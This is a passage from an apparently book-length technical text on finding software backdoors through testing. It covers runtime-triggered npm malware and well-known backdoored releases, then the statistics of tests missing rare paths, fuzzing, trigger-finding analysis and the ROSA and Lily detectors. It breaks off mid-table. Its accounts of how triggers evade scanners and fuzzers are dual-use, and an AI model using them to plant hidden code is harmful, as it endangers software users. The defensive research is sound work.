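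Installing the library doesn't store any items, so the path to the loader has probability zero during installation. An application that uses the library for its normal purpose constantly calls `set()` to store items. A scanner that monitors only the installation will therefore miss the loader however long it runs, while someone who monitors a realistic application as it runs has a good chance of catching it. The malware collected details of the machine, sent them out through Slack and Telegram, and fetched an encrypted second stage. It then deleted its own files and removed the trigger from the library, so anyone who inspected the installed copy afterwards would find less than the package had originally contained.

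The security company Checkmarx reported the npm package indexed-btree on 17 September 2026, three months after its first upload on 18 June. By then it had about two million downloads a week, according to the Japanese news report *悪性 npm「indexed-btree」、インストール時の防御を回避 実行時にマルウェアを起動* (三村, 2026), which also points out that downloads are not infections. Nobody has published a count of infected machines. The package's public GitHub repository did not contain the malicious code, so reading the source there would not have revealed it.

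OSV's *MAL-2026-6193* (2026), an entry in a public database of flawed and malicious packages, describes a related package with a narrower guard. The package, *ordered-btree*, also imitated sorted-btree, and its loader, in the same method, started only when a program stored an item under the key 100. An application that numbers its records from 1 would start the loader at the hundredth record, so a quick test with five records would miss it. Programs can meet this condition in fairly ordinary use, so the trigger needs no secret. But the attacker gave up control over when the loader ran, and a slightly larger test would have set it off.

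Checkmarx and others see the move away from install scripts as a reaction to npm 12, which stopped running them automatically. The dates complicate this explanation, because GitHub, which runs npm, officially released npm 12 in July 2026, after the 19 June OSV entry for ordered-btree. The attackers may have anticipated the change, or they may have had another reason to avoid install scripts, which scanners already watched. The ordered-btree entry was public one day after indexed-btree first appeared, yet indexed-btree stayed on npm for about three months.

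### How far the cases support the premises

The four backdoors support the premise that an attacker can activate hidden code on demand. Anyone who knew the trigger could activate the ProFTPD backdoor with a command, the vsFTPd backdoor with a username, and the PHP backdoor with a header. The XZ Utils backdoor also required the right key. The attackers behind the npm packages could not activate their code on demand, because the loaders ran only when the victims' own programs started them.

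These four attacks are limited evidence that attackers can predict what tests will miss. The ProFTPD and vsFTPd developers had no chance to test the backdoor before release, because the attackers added it to a finished package. The PHP change was in the repository for hours before people found it by reading the code. Only the XZ Utils attackers clearly worked out where and how people would build and run the code, and they got some of it wrong. None of the four attacks hid the payload in an existing branch that rarely runs anyway, such as an error handler. The cases support the more modest claim that an attacker can easily choose a secret that nobody will supply by accident.

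None of the published accounts of these four cases credits the discovery to a test that happened to supply the trigger. Kokkonis and colleagues later concluded that their automated tool would probably have stopped the three simpler attacks.

Known cases are a poor guide to how long backdoors usually last. Suppose attackers plant five careless backdoors, each of which is found within a week, and 15 careful ones that nobody ever finds. A list of known backdoors would include only the five careless ones, and a reader might conclude that backdoors rarely survive for long. The real list is similarly biased towards backdoors that break a signature, slow down a login or turn up in a change that somebody happens to read. If the memory search in XZ Utils had taken a hundredth of a second, Freund would have had one fewer symptom to investigate.

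## How often ordinary testing misses a rare path

Suppose each run of a program has the same probability *p* of following a certain path, and the runs don't influence one another. One run misses the path with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* runs all miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

For the hidden message in the postage function, *p* is 1 in 50,000 if test weights are drawn evenly from 1 to 50,000 grams. A set of 100 random tests misses the message 99.8% of the time. A set of 50,000, as many as there are possible weights, still misses it 37% of the time, because some weights repeat and others never come up.

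The table compares a path that one run in a million takes with a guard that accepts only one secret 32-bit number out of about 4.3 billion.

| Independent runs | All miss a one-in-a-million path | All miss a 32-bit secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.99998% |
| 1 million | 37% | 99.98% |
| 3 million | 5% | 99.93% |
| 1 billion | practically never | 79% |
| 13 billion | practically never | 5% |

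If each run has probability *p* of reaching the path, a 95% chance of at least one hit takes about 3/*p* runs, or three million for the one-in-a-million path. Avoiding repeated guesses helps only a little at first. A billion different guesses at the 32-bit number still have a 77% chance of all missing.

Each extra bit in the secret doubles the expected number of random guesses needed to find it. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) reports that Google's fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects. If all of them were random guesses at one guard, they would hit a 32-bit secret about every 37 seconds and a 64-bit secret about every 5,000 years. Many modern fuzzers do better than random guessing by observing the value that the input is compared against.

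The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Running a fixed suite of 2,000 tests every night gives 730,000 runs a year, but the last 728,000 mostly repeat the first 2,000. Böhme notes that most fuzzers don't vary the operating system, the processor type or the date, so *p* is zero for a guard that requires a different date.

### Every branch, but not every path

Developers usually judge a test suite by its coverage, not its number of runs. Consider a program with 20 independent yes-or-no branches in a row. Two tests, one taking the yes side of every branch and the other taking the no side, cover all 40 outcomes, so branch coverage is 100%. But they follow only two of the program's 2^20 = 1,048,576 paths. If each branch is equally likely to go either way, a million random tests still have a 39% chance of missing any particular path.

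Untested combinations can matter even when every line has run. In *A Metric for Measuring the Impact of Rare Paths on Program Coverage*, St. Amour, Tilevich and Gulzar give an example adapted from the XML library libxml. The program checks that its input begins with "DOC". If ">" comes next, it sets one variable to zero. If "ATT" follows, with or without the bracket, it multiplies a second variable by the first and fails if the result is zero. The inputs "DOC>X" and "DOCATT" together run both the assignment and the multiplication, but the program fails only when a single input, such as "DOC>ATT", runs them in that order.

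St. Amour and colleagues propose a coverage measure that weights each path by the inverse of its probability, so reaching a one-in-a-million path counts a thousand times as much as reaching a one-in-a-thousand path. In their experiments, this measure rose by up to 49.5% on average when fuzzers found unlikely paths, while branch coverage rose by up to 15.4%. To save computation, however, their tool treats each variable as having only 256 possible values. It would therefore put the chance of passing a guard with a 32-bit secret at 1 in 256, and give far too little weight to the path behind it.

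Böhme agrees with Hamlet and Taylor that passing every test in a suite gives no confidence that a program is correct, even at 100% branch coverage. That is a little too harsh for hidden functionality, because full branch coverage requires running any payload behind an explicit branch, as in the backdoors that Thomas and Francillon tabulated. But test suites rarely reach 100%, and the branches they miss are mostly the hard-to-reach ones.

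### Estimating what no run has shown yet

The miss formula requires *p*, which a tester doesn't know for a path that has never run, but the tester can still use the formula to put an upper limit on *p*. A failure with a probability above about 3/*n* per run would show up in *n* independent runs at least 95% of the time. After three million clean runs, a tester can be fairly confident that no failure is more common than one in a million, provided that the tests would have recognised it. Laplace's much older rule gives a single estimate instead of a limit. After *n* runs without a failure, it puts the probability that the next run fails at 1/(*n* + 2).

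Both methods ignore everything the runs did apart from not failing. The *Good-Turing estimate* uses more of the evidence. It puts the probability that the next run shows some new behaviour at

(number of behaviours seen exactly once) / (number of runs).

Suppose a post office's software handles 1,000 parcels. It takes the "light" route 620 times and the "heavy" route 371 times, reports a printer failure five times, and handles an old address form twice. One parcel needs a customs form and one is too long for the counter. Two behaviours have occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next parcel triggers a new behaviour is 2/1,000, or one in 500.

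This works because the 1,000 parcels show how often one parcel is unlike all the others. Only two were, the customs parcel and the overlong one, so the next parcel should be unlike all the earlier ones about 2 times in 1,000. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the estimate to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

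Ecologists use the same calculation to judge how many species a survey has missed, and Böhme applied it to fuzzing by treating each execution path as a species. In one experiment, the fuzzer AFL tested the image library libjpeg-turbo for a week. After 12 hours it had run 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths (counting each group of very similar paths as one), of which 447 had occurred only once. The estimated probability of a new path was therefore 447/63,600,000, or about seven in a million. After 24 hours the estimate was 95/124,800,000, or about eight in ten million, and the expected wait for the next new path had grown from a minute and a half to 15 minutes.

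AFL displays the time since the last new path, which is a much worse guide. That time was almost 18 minutes after 12 hours of fuzzing and 31 seconds after 24 hours, although new paths had become much rarer by then.

Böhme mainly uses the estimate to put an upper limit on the *residual risk*, the probability that the next input exposes an error after a campaign that found none. An input that exposes the first error shows a new behaviour by definition, so an error can't be more likely than a new behaviour. For the libjpeg-turbo campaign at 24 hours, this limit is 95 times higher than Laplace's estimate. Good-Turing counts all unfamiliar behaviour, including behaviour that the tests wouldn't flag as a failure, which Laplace's rule leaves out. The wider count suits someone worried about hidden code, because a backdoor can run without crashing anything.

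Böhme also uses the numbers of paths seen once and twice to estimate how many paths the fuzzer could find in unlimited time. This estimate is less steady. The counts at 12 hours give a total of about 6,370 paths, but after a week the estimate was 5,408, and the fuzzer had found 5,392.

### Errors in the estimates

The Good-Turing argument requires the next input to come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. This holds for a *blackbox* fuzzer, which generates inputs without observing how the program runs on them. AFL, a *greybox* fuzzer, keeps every input that reaches new code and modifies the kept inputs to create more, so its distribution shifts with each discovery.

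Suppose an error needs three particular bytes, and each correct byte leads to new code. A blind guess gets all three right once in 16.8 million tries. Once the fuzzer has kept an input with the first two bytes right, a random change to the third succeeds once in 256 tries. The probability of finding the error rises during the campaign, so an estimate averaged over the earlier inputs is too low, an effect called *adaptive bias*. In the libjpeg-turbo experiment, a forecast made after ten minutes put statement coverage at 71.7% by the fifteen-minute mark, but the fuzzer reached 83.3%.

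*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) finds that the blackbox estimates substantially understate the risk in greybox campaigns, although Böhme had expected the bias to shrink as discoveries became rarer. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk. The paper also proposes new estimators that allow for the shifting distribution.

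In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues predicted how fast a campaign will find new code later on. They divided each campaign into stretches during which the distribution changes little, then shuffled the runs within each stretch to imitate a blackbox fuzzer. On four of five programs, their predictions had less than a tenth of the error of the standard method from ecology.

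A second problem pushes the estimate the other way when testers count lines or blocks of code instead of whole paths. A single run can enter unfamiliar code and add hundreds of blocks that no other run has visited. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe an imaginary program in which four blocks have run exactly once after 99 runs. The 100th run enters a rarely visited section, and the number of blocks that have run exactly once jumps to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such block, of which there are three, so the estimate is 0.03.

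In tests with a blackbox fuzzer on eight real programs, the new method's median error was about a fifth of the old one's. For the database program SQLite, the probability of reaching new code fell to one in 10,000 after about five and a half hours. The new method's estimate fell to that level some 20 minutes later, while the old method's still hadn't after 24 hours.

Even the better estimate is a loose limit on the probability of finding a bug. In four programs with discoverable bugs, it was too high by a factor of roughly 40 to 350, while the old estimate was too high by a factor of roughly 120 to 3,600. These errors are on the safe side because they lead testers to continue for too long. The results were less reassuring for greybox fuzzing, where one of the 2021 estimators was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program and another was typically too high by a factor of about 70.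 Testers who end a greybox campaign with an estimated risk of one in a million therefore still know rather little about the true risk.

A tester may also want the probability of reaching one specific line that has never run. *Statistical Reachability Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2023) compared sampling with symbolic methods on 32 small Java programs. In one program, only one of about 4.3 billion possible values, the number 1,000, leads to the chosen line. In several others, no input does. After about two million runs without a hit, the sampling estimate was one in a million in all these cases, because it depended only on the number of runs.

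The paper counts these estimates as successes, which is reasonable for measuring a program's reliability. But someone looking for a hidden branch needs to distinguish a line that one value can reach from a line that no value can reach. The probabilistic symbolic execution of Geldenhuys and colleagues did distinguish them, giving a tiny probability for the first program and zero for others where the line was unreachable. However, it produced correct answers for only 15 of the 32 programs, while sampling did so for all of them.

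Lee and Böhme's improved sampling method also uses the program's structure, starting from the nearest code that has run and counting the branches between that code and the target. On ten larger programs, this brought the average error below a factor of ten with only a tenth of the runs normally needed to reach the target. Some targets were very rare, including a line in the font library FreeType that about one input in 12 million reaches. However, the method doesn't account for what each branch requires. After a million runs that all reach line 8 of the postage function but never line 9, it would give line 9 a probability of about two in a million, whether the guard required one particular weight or a 20-character password.

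### From "no failure seen" to "low risk"

A clean test record should reassure a reviewer only to the extent that the tests were likely to run the hidden code. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a program contains a backdoor, and that the tests would detect the backdoor if it ran. If random inputs trigger it once in a million runs, three million clean runs lower the reviewer's estimate to about 0.5%. If the backdoor requires a 32-bit secret, a billion blind guesses lower the estimate only to about 8%. With a 64-bit secret, the same number of guesses leaves it practically unchanged at 10%.

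The Good-Turing estimate doesn't help detect a backdoor triggered by a 64-bit secret. If one of two otherwise identical programs had such a backdoor, the same blind fuzzing campaign would almost certainly follow the same visible paths in both and count the same number of one-off behaviours. The estimate could fall to one in a billion and be correct for both, since far fewer than one in a billion inputs trigger the backdoor.

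The reviewer's calculation also optimistically assumed that the tests would detect every hit. If they detect only a fraction *q* of the hits, the probability of missing the backdoor becomes (1 − *pq*)^*n*. Böhme therefore limits the guarantees to errors that the checking tool can detect. Common tools check for faults such as memory errors and deadlocks, but a login that succeeds with a secret password causes neither.

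These probabilities also depend on who supplies the inputs. The vsFTPd backdoor opened when a username contained ":)". If a tester generates usernames of eight random printable characters, about one in 1,300 contains that pair, so 3,900 attempts give a 95% chance of triggering the backdoor. Real users hardly ever have such a name, so years of normal operation might not trigger it, while an attacker who types the pair deliberately triggers it every time.

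A low probability limits the expected harm from accidental failures. If a failure costs €10,000 and happens once in a billion requests, a service with 100 million requests a year can expect to lose €1,000 a year from it. But this calculation holds only if nobody is trying to cause the failure. An attacker who knows the trigger can send it a hundred times in one afternoon and cause a million euros of damage, even if the failure rate for everyone else's requests is still one in a billion.

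## Testing that searches for hidden triggers

Guessing a 32-bit secret blindly takes billions of runs, but testers can do better because the guard is part of the program. A tool can observe how the program checks an input and use that information to improve the next guess, calculate an input that passes, or override the check. Dynamic analysis still gives information only about code that runs, and the main response to that limitation is to use these tools to make much more of the code run.

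Reaching the hidden code is only half the job, because the tester also needs a way of noticing that it ran.

### Learning from near misses

AFL++, the successor to the fuzzer AFL, starts from a few sample inputs called *seeds*. According to Kokkonis and colleagues, it runs the program on slightly changed copies of a seed, while extra code inside the program records which arrows of the control-flow graph each run follows. Like AFL, it keeps only the inputs that reach new code and uses them as further seeds. In Böhme's libjpeg-turbo experiment, AFL repeated this loop about 1,450 times a second. If only the machine code is available, AFL++ can run the program in an emulator, which imitates a processor in software, but this is slower.

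The method works well when a program checks its input in small steps, but compiled programs often compare several bytes at once. Suppose the post office software reads a four-character service code and runs a hidden branch for one particular code. If it compares all four bytes in a single operation, a guess with three correct bytes follows the same path as a guess with none, so the fuzzer discards it. Finding the 32-bit code then takes about 4.3 billion random guesses on average.

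*Comparison splitting* removes this obstacle. When the tester compiles the program for fuzzing, the compiler replaces the single comparison with four smaller ones:

```
if code[0] == "K":
    if code[1] == "7":
        if code[2] == "Q":
            if code[3] == "2":
                print("You found the hidden branch.")
```

The program gives the same results as before, but each correct byte now sends it down a new branch, so the fuzzer can find the bytes one at a time. Each byte takes 256 tries on average, so all four take about 1,024.

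That figure applies when the fuzzer changes only the byte that matters. If it changes one random byte of a 1,000-byte file each time, it needs about a million tries, which would take 12 minutes at AFL's speed in the libjpeg-turbo experiment. Blind guessing at the same speed would take about 34 days, even if the fuzzer changed only the four bytes that matter.

A programmer nicknamed laf-intel first developed the technique, according to the AFL++ documentation page *laf-intel instrumentation*. *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016), which announced the technique, explains that it also splits comparisons of whole strings, which many programs use to check passwords. AFL++ has a second technique for the same problem, which finds the input bytes that reach a comparison and copies the expected value into them. This can succeed within a few tries.

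Neither technique helps if the program scrambles the input before checking it. A *cryptographic hash* is a short value calculated from data in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. If the guard compares the hash of the service code with a stored hash, comparison splitting still lets the fuzzer detect when the first byte of the hash is right. But any further change to the service code changes the whole hash, so the first byte usually stops matching while the fuzzer looks for the second.

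### Calculating the trigger

Malware analysts faced hidden triggers long before anyone used fuzzers to look for backdoors. When they ran a suspicious program on an isolated test machine, it often did nothing because it was waiting for a date, a file or a command. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis*, addressed this by making the program follow both paths wherever it checked for such a trigger.

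Their system labels values that come from sources such as the clock, files and the network, and tracks the labels as the program copies these values and calculates with them. Whenever a branch depends on a labelled value, the system saves a snapshot of the program's memory. It later returns to the snapshot, changes the value so that the branch goes the other way, and lets the program continue.

On the postage function, with the weight as the labelled value, the search would go as follows.

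1. The first run uses 500 grams. The system saves snapshot A at line 2, where the program takes the "light" branch, and snapshot B at line 8, where it skips the message.
2. The system returns to B and looks for a weight that is equal to 48,611 but no more than 1,000, as the "light" branch requires. No such weight exists, so it abandons this route.
3. It returns to A and picks a weight above 1,000, say 1,001. The program takes the "heavy" branch and again skips the message at line 8, where the system saves snapshot C.
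4. It returns to C and looks for a weight that is above 1,000 and equal to 48,611. It sets the weight to 48,611, and the message appears.

The search finds the message on the third attempt, whereas trying random weights between 1 and 50,000 would take about 50,000 attempts. It also reveals the condition that triggers the message, which a lucky random guess would not. The system has to update every copy of the weight and every value calculated from it, so that the program stays in a state that a real input could produce.

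Moser and colleagues tested the system on 308 malware samples from an antivirus company. In 172 of them, a branch depended on a labelled value, and in 151 of those the system increased the amount of code that ran by more than 10%. The largest increase, to about 35 times the original amount, came from a worm that ran its payload only if its own file name contained specific text.

Saving or restoring a snapshot took only about four milliseconds, so the analysis time depended mainly on the number of paths. The researchers allowed 20 seconds per path and 100 seconds per sample, and 42% of the samples still had unexplored paths when the time ran out. The system could reverse only simple calculations, such as adding a constant, and could not reverse hashes.

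Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues (2007), in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, used symbolic execution together with a *constraint solver*, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas, or proves that there are none. Their tool, MineSweeper, works in a loop:

1. The analyst chooses the kinds of input that might contain the trigger, for example the clock. MineSweeper can suggest candidates by monitoring what the program reads.
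2. MineSweeper treats the chosen inputs as unknowns and runs everything else with ordinary values, which keeps the formulas short.
3. At each branch that depends on an unknown, it writes down the path condition for both directions and gives them to the solver.
4. If the solver finds values that fit, MineSweeper adds the path to its list. It can also run the malware with those values, so that the analyst can see what happens. If the solver proves that no values fit, or takes too long, MineSweeper moves on to another path.

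The researchers tested MineSweeper on four real programs. It took nine minutes to work out that the email worm NetSky attacked on 26 February 2004 between 6 and 9 in the morning. The worm MyDoom took 28 minutes, and the network attack tool TFN took 21. A commercial keylogger took two minutes, but only after the researchers replaced a text-search function with a short description of what it does. MineSweeper had been working through that function one character at a time.

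These times are short partly because the programs' trigger checks were simple. In each program, only two to 14 branches depended on the chosen inputs, and at most about one instruction in 20,000 involved an unknown value. A web server or PDF reader has far more branches that depend on its input, so it has many more paths to explore.

Faster computers haven't removed this problem. *Malware Analysis with Symbolic Execution and Graph Kernel* (2022) still reports that symbolic execution can explore only a limited set of paths in reasonable time because programs have so many possible states. The survey *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) lists triggers with several stages of checks as an open research question. Hashes also remain a problem. In an example from Brumley and colleagues, an attack starts only if the hash of an input equals a fixed value, and the solver may not find such an input.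 They suggest that the tool could then explore the guarded code anyway, without knowing whether any input reaches it.

### Forcing the branch

*X-Force* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, 2014) made that the normal procedure. The tool first runs a program on random input, then runs it repeatedly, each time reversing the outcome of a few branches, whatever their conditions require. In the postage function, it would enter line 9 even with a weight of 500 grams.

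The forced code can crash if it depends on data that the program never prepared. For example, if the program would normally have created a customer record before reaching the branch, the forced run crashes when it tries to read the missing record. X-Force intercepts such an access, allocates memory for the record, and corrects the program's other references to it.

To do this, the tool has to track memory accesses and address calculations throughout the run, which makes it slow. *PMP*, by You, Zhang and colleagues, reports that it takes 473 times as long as a normal run. Their own tool fills a block of memory in advance with random values, chosen so that if the program mistakes one for a memory address, it leads back into the same block. This made forced execution 84 times faster and exposed 98% more malicious behaviour in 400 malware samples.

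A forced run can get past a hash or signature check that would stop a fuzzer or a solver, but it doesn't tell the analyst which input triggers the code, or whether one exists. In the post office fragment with five messages, forced execution would print "no number is both", which is in dead code, as easily as "one exact weight".

A more serious problem for finding backdoors is that forcing the password check to succeed grants access even in a login program with no backdoor, so almost any program that protects something would appear to have one. Malware analysts can accept this because they already distrust the program and want to see everything it might do. Someone checking a legitimate server needs an actual input that gives an attacker access.

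### Recognising a backdoor that runs

A *test oracle* is the rule for deciding whether a run counts as wrong or suspicious. Fuzzing usually treats a crash as wrong, and testers often add *sanitizers*, extra checks that stop the program on errors such as memory misuse. Neither catches a competently written backdoor, so a fuzzer may find the secret password, keep it as a seed because it led to new code, and report nothing.

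The trigger would then be somewhere in the fuzzer's collection of seeds, but nobody is likely to examine every seed by hand. In eight-hour campaigns by Kokkonis and colleagues, the average number of seeds per program ranged from 167 to about 12,000.

An oracle that defines what the program should do for every input would require a complete specification or a second, trustworthy version of the program. *Metamorphic testing* needs neither. It checks whether the results for related inputs are related in the expected way. For example, the postage function should behave the same way for parcels of 48,610 and 48,611 grams. If it prints a message for only one of them, the tester can see that something is odd without knowing the correct price.

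### ROSA: comparing similar inputs

Kokkonis and colleagues built their backdoor detector ROSA on this idea. They group inputs into *input families*, sets of inputs that the program's specification treats as similar. Inputs in the same family should follow similar paths and have similar effects outside the program. One of their examples is sudo, a Unix tool that lets a user run a command as somebody else after entering a password. All wrong passwords belong to one family, because each should lead to an error message. In a copy of sudo with a hard-coded password, entering one of these wrong passwords runs the command instead.

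ROSA observes a program's effects through its *system calls*, the requests it makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. A program needs these calls to do anything outside its own memory. ROSA records which types of call occur during a run, but not their details, such as the name of the file being opened.

ROSA does not require a list of input families in advance. In the first phase, it fuzzes the program for one minute and stores inputs that follow different combinations of arrows in the control-flow graph. One minute of fuzzing is unlikely to trigger a backdoor, so the stored inputs should represent normal behaviour. In the second phase, ROSA fuzzes for hours and compares each new input with the stored input whose arrows are most similar.

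The table shows a made-up example from a program with a login.

| Input | Arrows followed | System calls |
|---|---|---|
| Stored: a wrong password | 1, 2 | read, write |
| Stored: a request for help | 1, 3, 4 | read, write, open a file |
| New: the secret password | 1, 2, 5 | read, write, start a program |

The new input differs from the wrong password in one arrow (5) and from the request for help in four (2, 3, 4 and 5). ROSA therefore compares it with the wrong password. Of the two, only the new input starts a program, so ROSA reports it.

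An expert then has to look at the two inputs and the calls that differ, because the closest stored input may belong to another family. The one-minute phase can miss legitimate families, which causes false alarms later. It can also hit the backdoor by chance and store the trigger as normal behaviour. That happened in 5.56% of the runs but never prevented ROSA from detecting the backdoor.

To test the tool, the researchers built a benchmark, ROSARUM, of 17 programs that each contain a backdoor. Seven of the backdoors are real: four in router software and the ones in PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. The researchers chose these after following up 15 reports of real backdoors. They couldn't obtain samples of four others and couldn't get two to run. One turned out to be harmless, and they left out XZ Utils because a fuzzer would have to break its cryptography. The remaining ten backdoors in the benchmark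 are artificial. One is the sudo example, and a researcher who had not worked on ROSA planted the other nine in widely used open-source programs. ROSA's developers searched for those nine without knowing how they worked.

The researchers ran ROSA ten times on each program, using eight processor cores for eight hours per run. They report that it found all 17 backdoors, in an hour and a half on average, but the results for individual programs are more mixed.

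| Program | Failed runs out of 10 | Average time to find the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Belkin router, standard seeds | 10 | not found |
| Belkin router, specialised seeds | 3 | 3 h 49 min |
| ProFTPD | 4 | 3 h 38 min |
| libsndfile (sound files) | 3 | 5 h 5 min |
| libpng (images) | 2 | 2 h 25 min |
| Lua (programming language) | 1 | 4 h 8 min |
| PHP, the 2021 backdoor | 1 | 2 h 4 min |
| Each of the other 11 programs | 0 | between 1.5 min and 1 h 5 min |

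The fuzzer succeeded in 156 of the 180 runs (87%). The count of 17 out of 17 depends on the second set of Belkin runs. The fuzzer never triggered the Belkin backdoor with the standard seeds for web servers, but did in seven of ten runs after the researchers supplied seeds focused on web addresses, where the trigger was. They argue that a web address is a natural place to hide a trigger, which is reasonable, but they already knew where this one was. The average of an hour and a half excludes the ten Belkin runs with standard seeds.

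In all 24 failed runs, the fuzzer never produced the trigger. Whenever the fuzzer did produce it, ROSA recognised the backdoor. So on these programs the new oracle worked better than the search, and most of the remaining difficulty was the familiar problem of finding inputs that reach the code.

An expert had to inspect about seven suspicious inputs per program, at roughly two minutes each, to have a 95% chance of finding the real trigger or, if the run had failed, to rule out all the reports. For the database program SQLite, the average was 26 inputs, or nearly an hour's work. Stringer, a static tool, was far faster but found only four of the 17 backdoors.

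The length of the first phase is a weak point. Kokkonis and colleagues tried durations from 30 seconds to 20 minutes on ROSARUM, chose one minute, and reported their main results on the same 17 programs. At least 72% of the runs succeeded with each setting. But in a later paper on a second detector, they say that users must carefully adjust this setting to the program and the computer, and someone with an unfamiliar program has no known backdoor to adjust it on.

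### Lily: comparing old and new versions

A company can accept several hours of fuzzing and a handful of false alarms when it checks router software before installing it everywhere, but that is too much for a project that tests every commit. Kokkonis and colleagues developed Lily for such projects. It looks for backdoors in the changes between two versions of a program.

Lily starts with the seeds it saved when it checked earlier versions. It runs the new version on all of them and records the set of system-call types for each run. These sets represent the new version's normal behaviour. It then fuzzes the new version for ten minutes and reports an input only if both of the following are true:

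- The input produces a set of system-call types that isn't among the normal ones.
- The old version doesn't produce the same set when it runs on that input.

Looking only for unusual behaviour, or only for new behaviour, would raise too many false alarms. The first approach flagged 14% of the runs on harmless commits and the second flagged 10%, while flagging only behaviour that was both unusual and new reduced this to 0.2%. The combination often ignores a harmless new feature because ordinary inputs already use it, and it ignores an unusual function that has been in the program for years because the old version had it too.

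When Lily reports an input, it also looks for changed lines of code that the input ran and that led to the suspicious system calls. The compromised vsFTPd release differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines in five files, and Lily narrowed these down to seven lines in one file. For PHP, the differences between releases averaged more than two million lines, and Lily's reports averaged 11 lines.

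The researchers used the 13 open-source programs from ROSARUM and ran Lily 20 times on each change.

| Changes tested | Number of changes | Runs that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits with a backdoor | 13 | 233 of 260 (90%) |
| Releases with a backdoor | 50 | 828 of 1,000 (83%) |
| Harmless commits | 432 | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) |
| Harmless releases | 50 | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

Lily detected every backdoor in at least one of 20 runs, but a project would normally run it once per commit. The chance that a single run detects the backdoor depends on the program. For libsndfile, Lily detected the backdoored commit in 13 of 20 runs, so a single run would miss it about 35% of the time. Three independent runs would all miss it about 4% of the time and would take only half an hour.

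For releases, the results depended heavily on the fuzzing harness. Lily detected the backdoors in libpng, libsndfile and ProFTPD in only 39% to 43% of the release runs. The researchers attribute this to the old releases' early harnesses, since detection was generally better with the mature harnesses used for the commits. Fuzzing for up to an hour instead of ten minutes raised detection only slightly. More time doesn't help if the harness never calls the code that contains the backdoor.

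Most of the false alarms also came from a few releases and commits. Two harmless libsndfile releases accounted for 40 of the 43 false alarms on releases. They set off an alarm in every run, so repeating the test would not have cleared them. Of the 17 false alarms on commits, 12 came from four PHP commits that merged many changes at once.

Lily's false alarm rate of 0.2% is low for a security tool, but backdoors are much rarer than that. If a project makes 10,000 commits and one contains a backdoor, Lily would raise about 20 false alarms and have a 90% chance of catching the backdoor. Maintainers could probably check this many reports, since each points to only a few lines, but they would have to keep checking carefully even after many false alarms.

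Kokkonis and colleagues think the tool Lily would have stopped the PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd attacks. In 20 runs on each program's backdoored change, Lily detected the vsFTPd backdoor every time, the PHP backdoor 16 times and the ProFTPD backdoor 14 times. When they reproduced the sequence of changes in the PHP attack, Lily detected both insertions of the backdoor at a rate of 80% and raised no alarm when the backdoor was removed.

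The ProFTPD and vsFTPd backdoors were only in the release packages, so checking the projects' own commits would have missed them. Lily could have helped only if a Linux distribution or another recipient had used it to compare the new package with an older one. Lily also cannot detect a backdoor that was already in the old version, because both versions then behave alike. The researchers suggest searching an existing program once with ROSA before using Lily on later changes.

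Lily also depends on its saved seeds being trustworthy. If an attacker gets unusual inputs into the collection, Lily may classify the backdoor's behaviour as normal. When the researchers simulated this, detection fell to 54% for commits and 46% for releases. A stricter mode that removes doubtful seeds restored the original detection rates, but false alarms rose to about 3% for commits and 18% for releases.

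### What the benchmark contains

ROSA and Lily can recognise a backdoor only by its system calls. This suits backdoors that open a command line or delete files, and all those in ROSARUM cause some change in the types of call. Several of them use only types that are also common in ordinary runs, but ROSA still detected them because the calls were unusual for that kind of input. However, a hidden branch in the post office software that set the price to zero for one customer would only change a number in memory. The program might then make the same types of call as for any other parcel, in which case neither tool would detect the backdoor.

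The triggers in ROSARUM are also fairly easy for a modern fuzzer to find. They are mostly fixed text or particular values in a file or network request, which comparison splitting and copying were designed to find. The vsFTPd trigger is only two characters long. None of the 17 triggers is described as depending on a date, a location or a fault in the machine, and most fuzzers don't vary those conditions. MineSweeper treats the clock as an unknown, which suits date triggers better, but its results come from four malicious programs with few relevant branches.

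Each program in the benchmark contains a single backdoor with a single kind of guard. The researchers didn't measure how detection changes as the same guard is made stricter. Their success rates of 83% to 90% therefore apply to triggers of roughly this difficulty, and are little evidence of how often testing would find a backdoor whose guard an attacker has designed to be satisfied as rarely as possible.

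## Treating unexecuted code as suspect

If a backdoor stays hidden because the tests never execute it, a defender can look for it in the unexecuted code, and either read that code closely or remove it. Hardware researchers developed this idea first, and it suits hardware better than software.

Engineers write a chip's design in a language much like a programming language, and tools convert it into gates and wires. A malicious engineer can therefore plant a backdoor in a processor much as a programmer can in a program. But hardware bugs are often expensive to fix once a chip is in use, so manufacturers test heavily before production. According to *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components*, reputable companies often have testing teams much larger than their design teams. After that much testing, it is unusual for any part of the design to have never had an effect.

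### Circuits that have no effect during tests

The obvious method is to list the lines that no test ran, but tests can run every line and still miss a combination. Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010), in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, illustrate this with a small circuit, which looks like this in Python:

```
x = normal if a == 0 else hidden
y = normal if b == 0 else hidden
out = x if a == 0 else y
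```

The hidden value reaches the output only if `a` and `b` are both 1. Tests of the other three combinations run every part of every line, yet the output is always the normal value.

The researchers' method, *Unused Circuit Identification* (UCI), looks for logic that has no effect during testing, even if it runs. It lists every pair of signals in which data can flow from one to the other, then compares the two signals throughout the tests. If they ever differ, the logic between them had an effect, so UCI removes the pair from the list. The example starts with eight pairs.

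| Test | x | y | out | Pairs crossed off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
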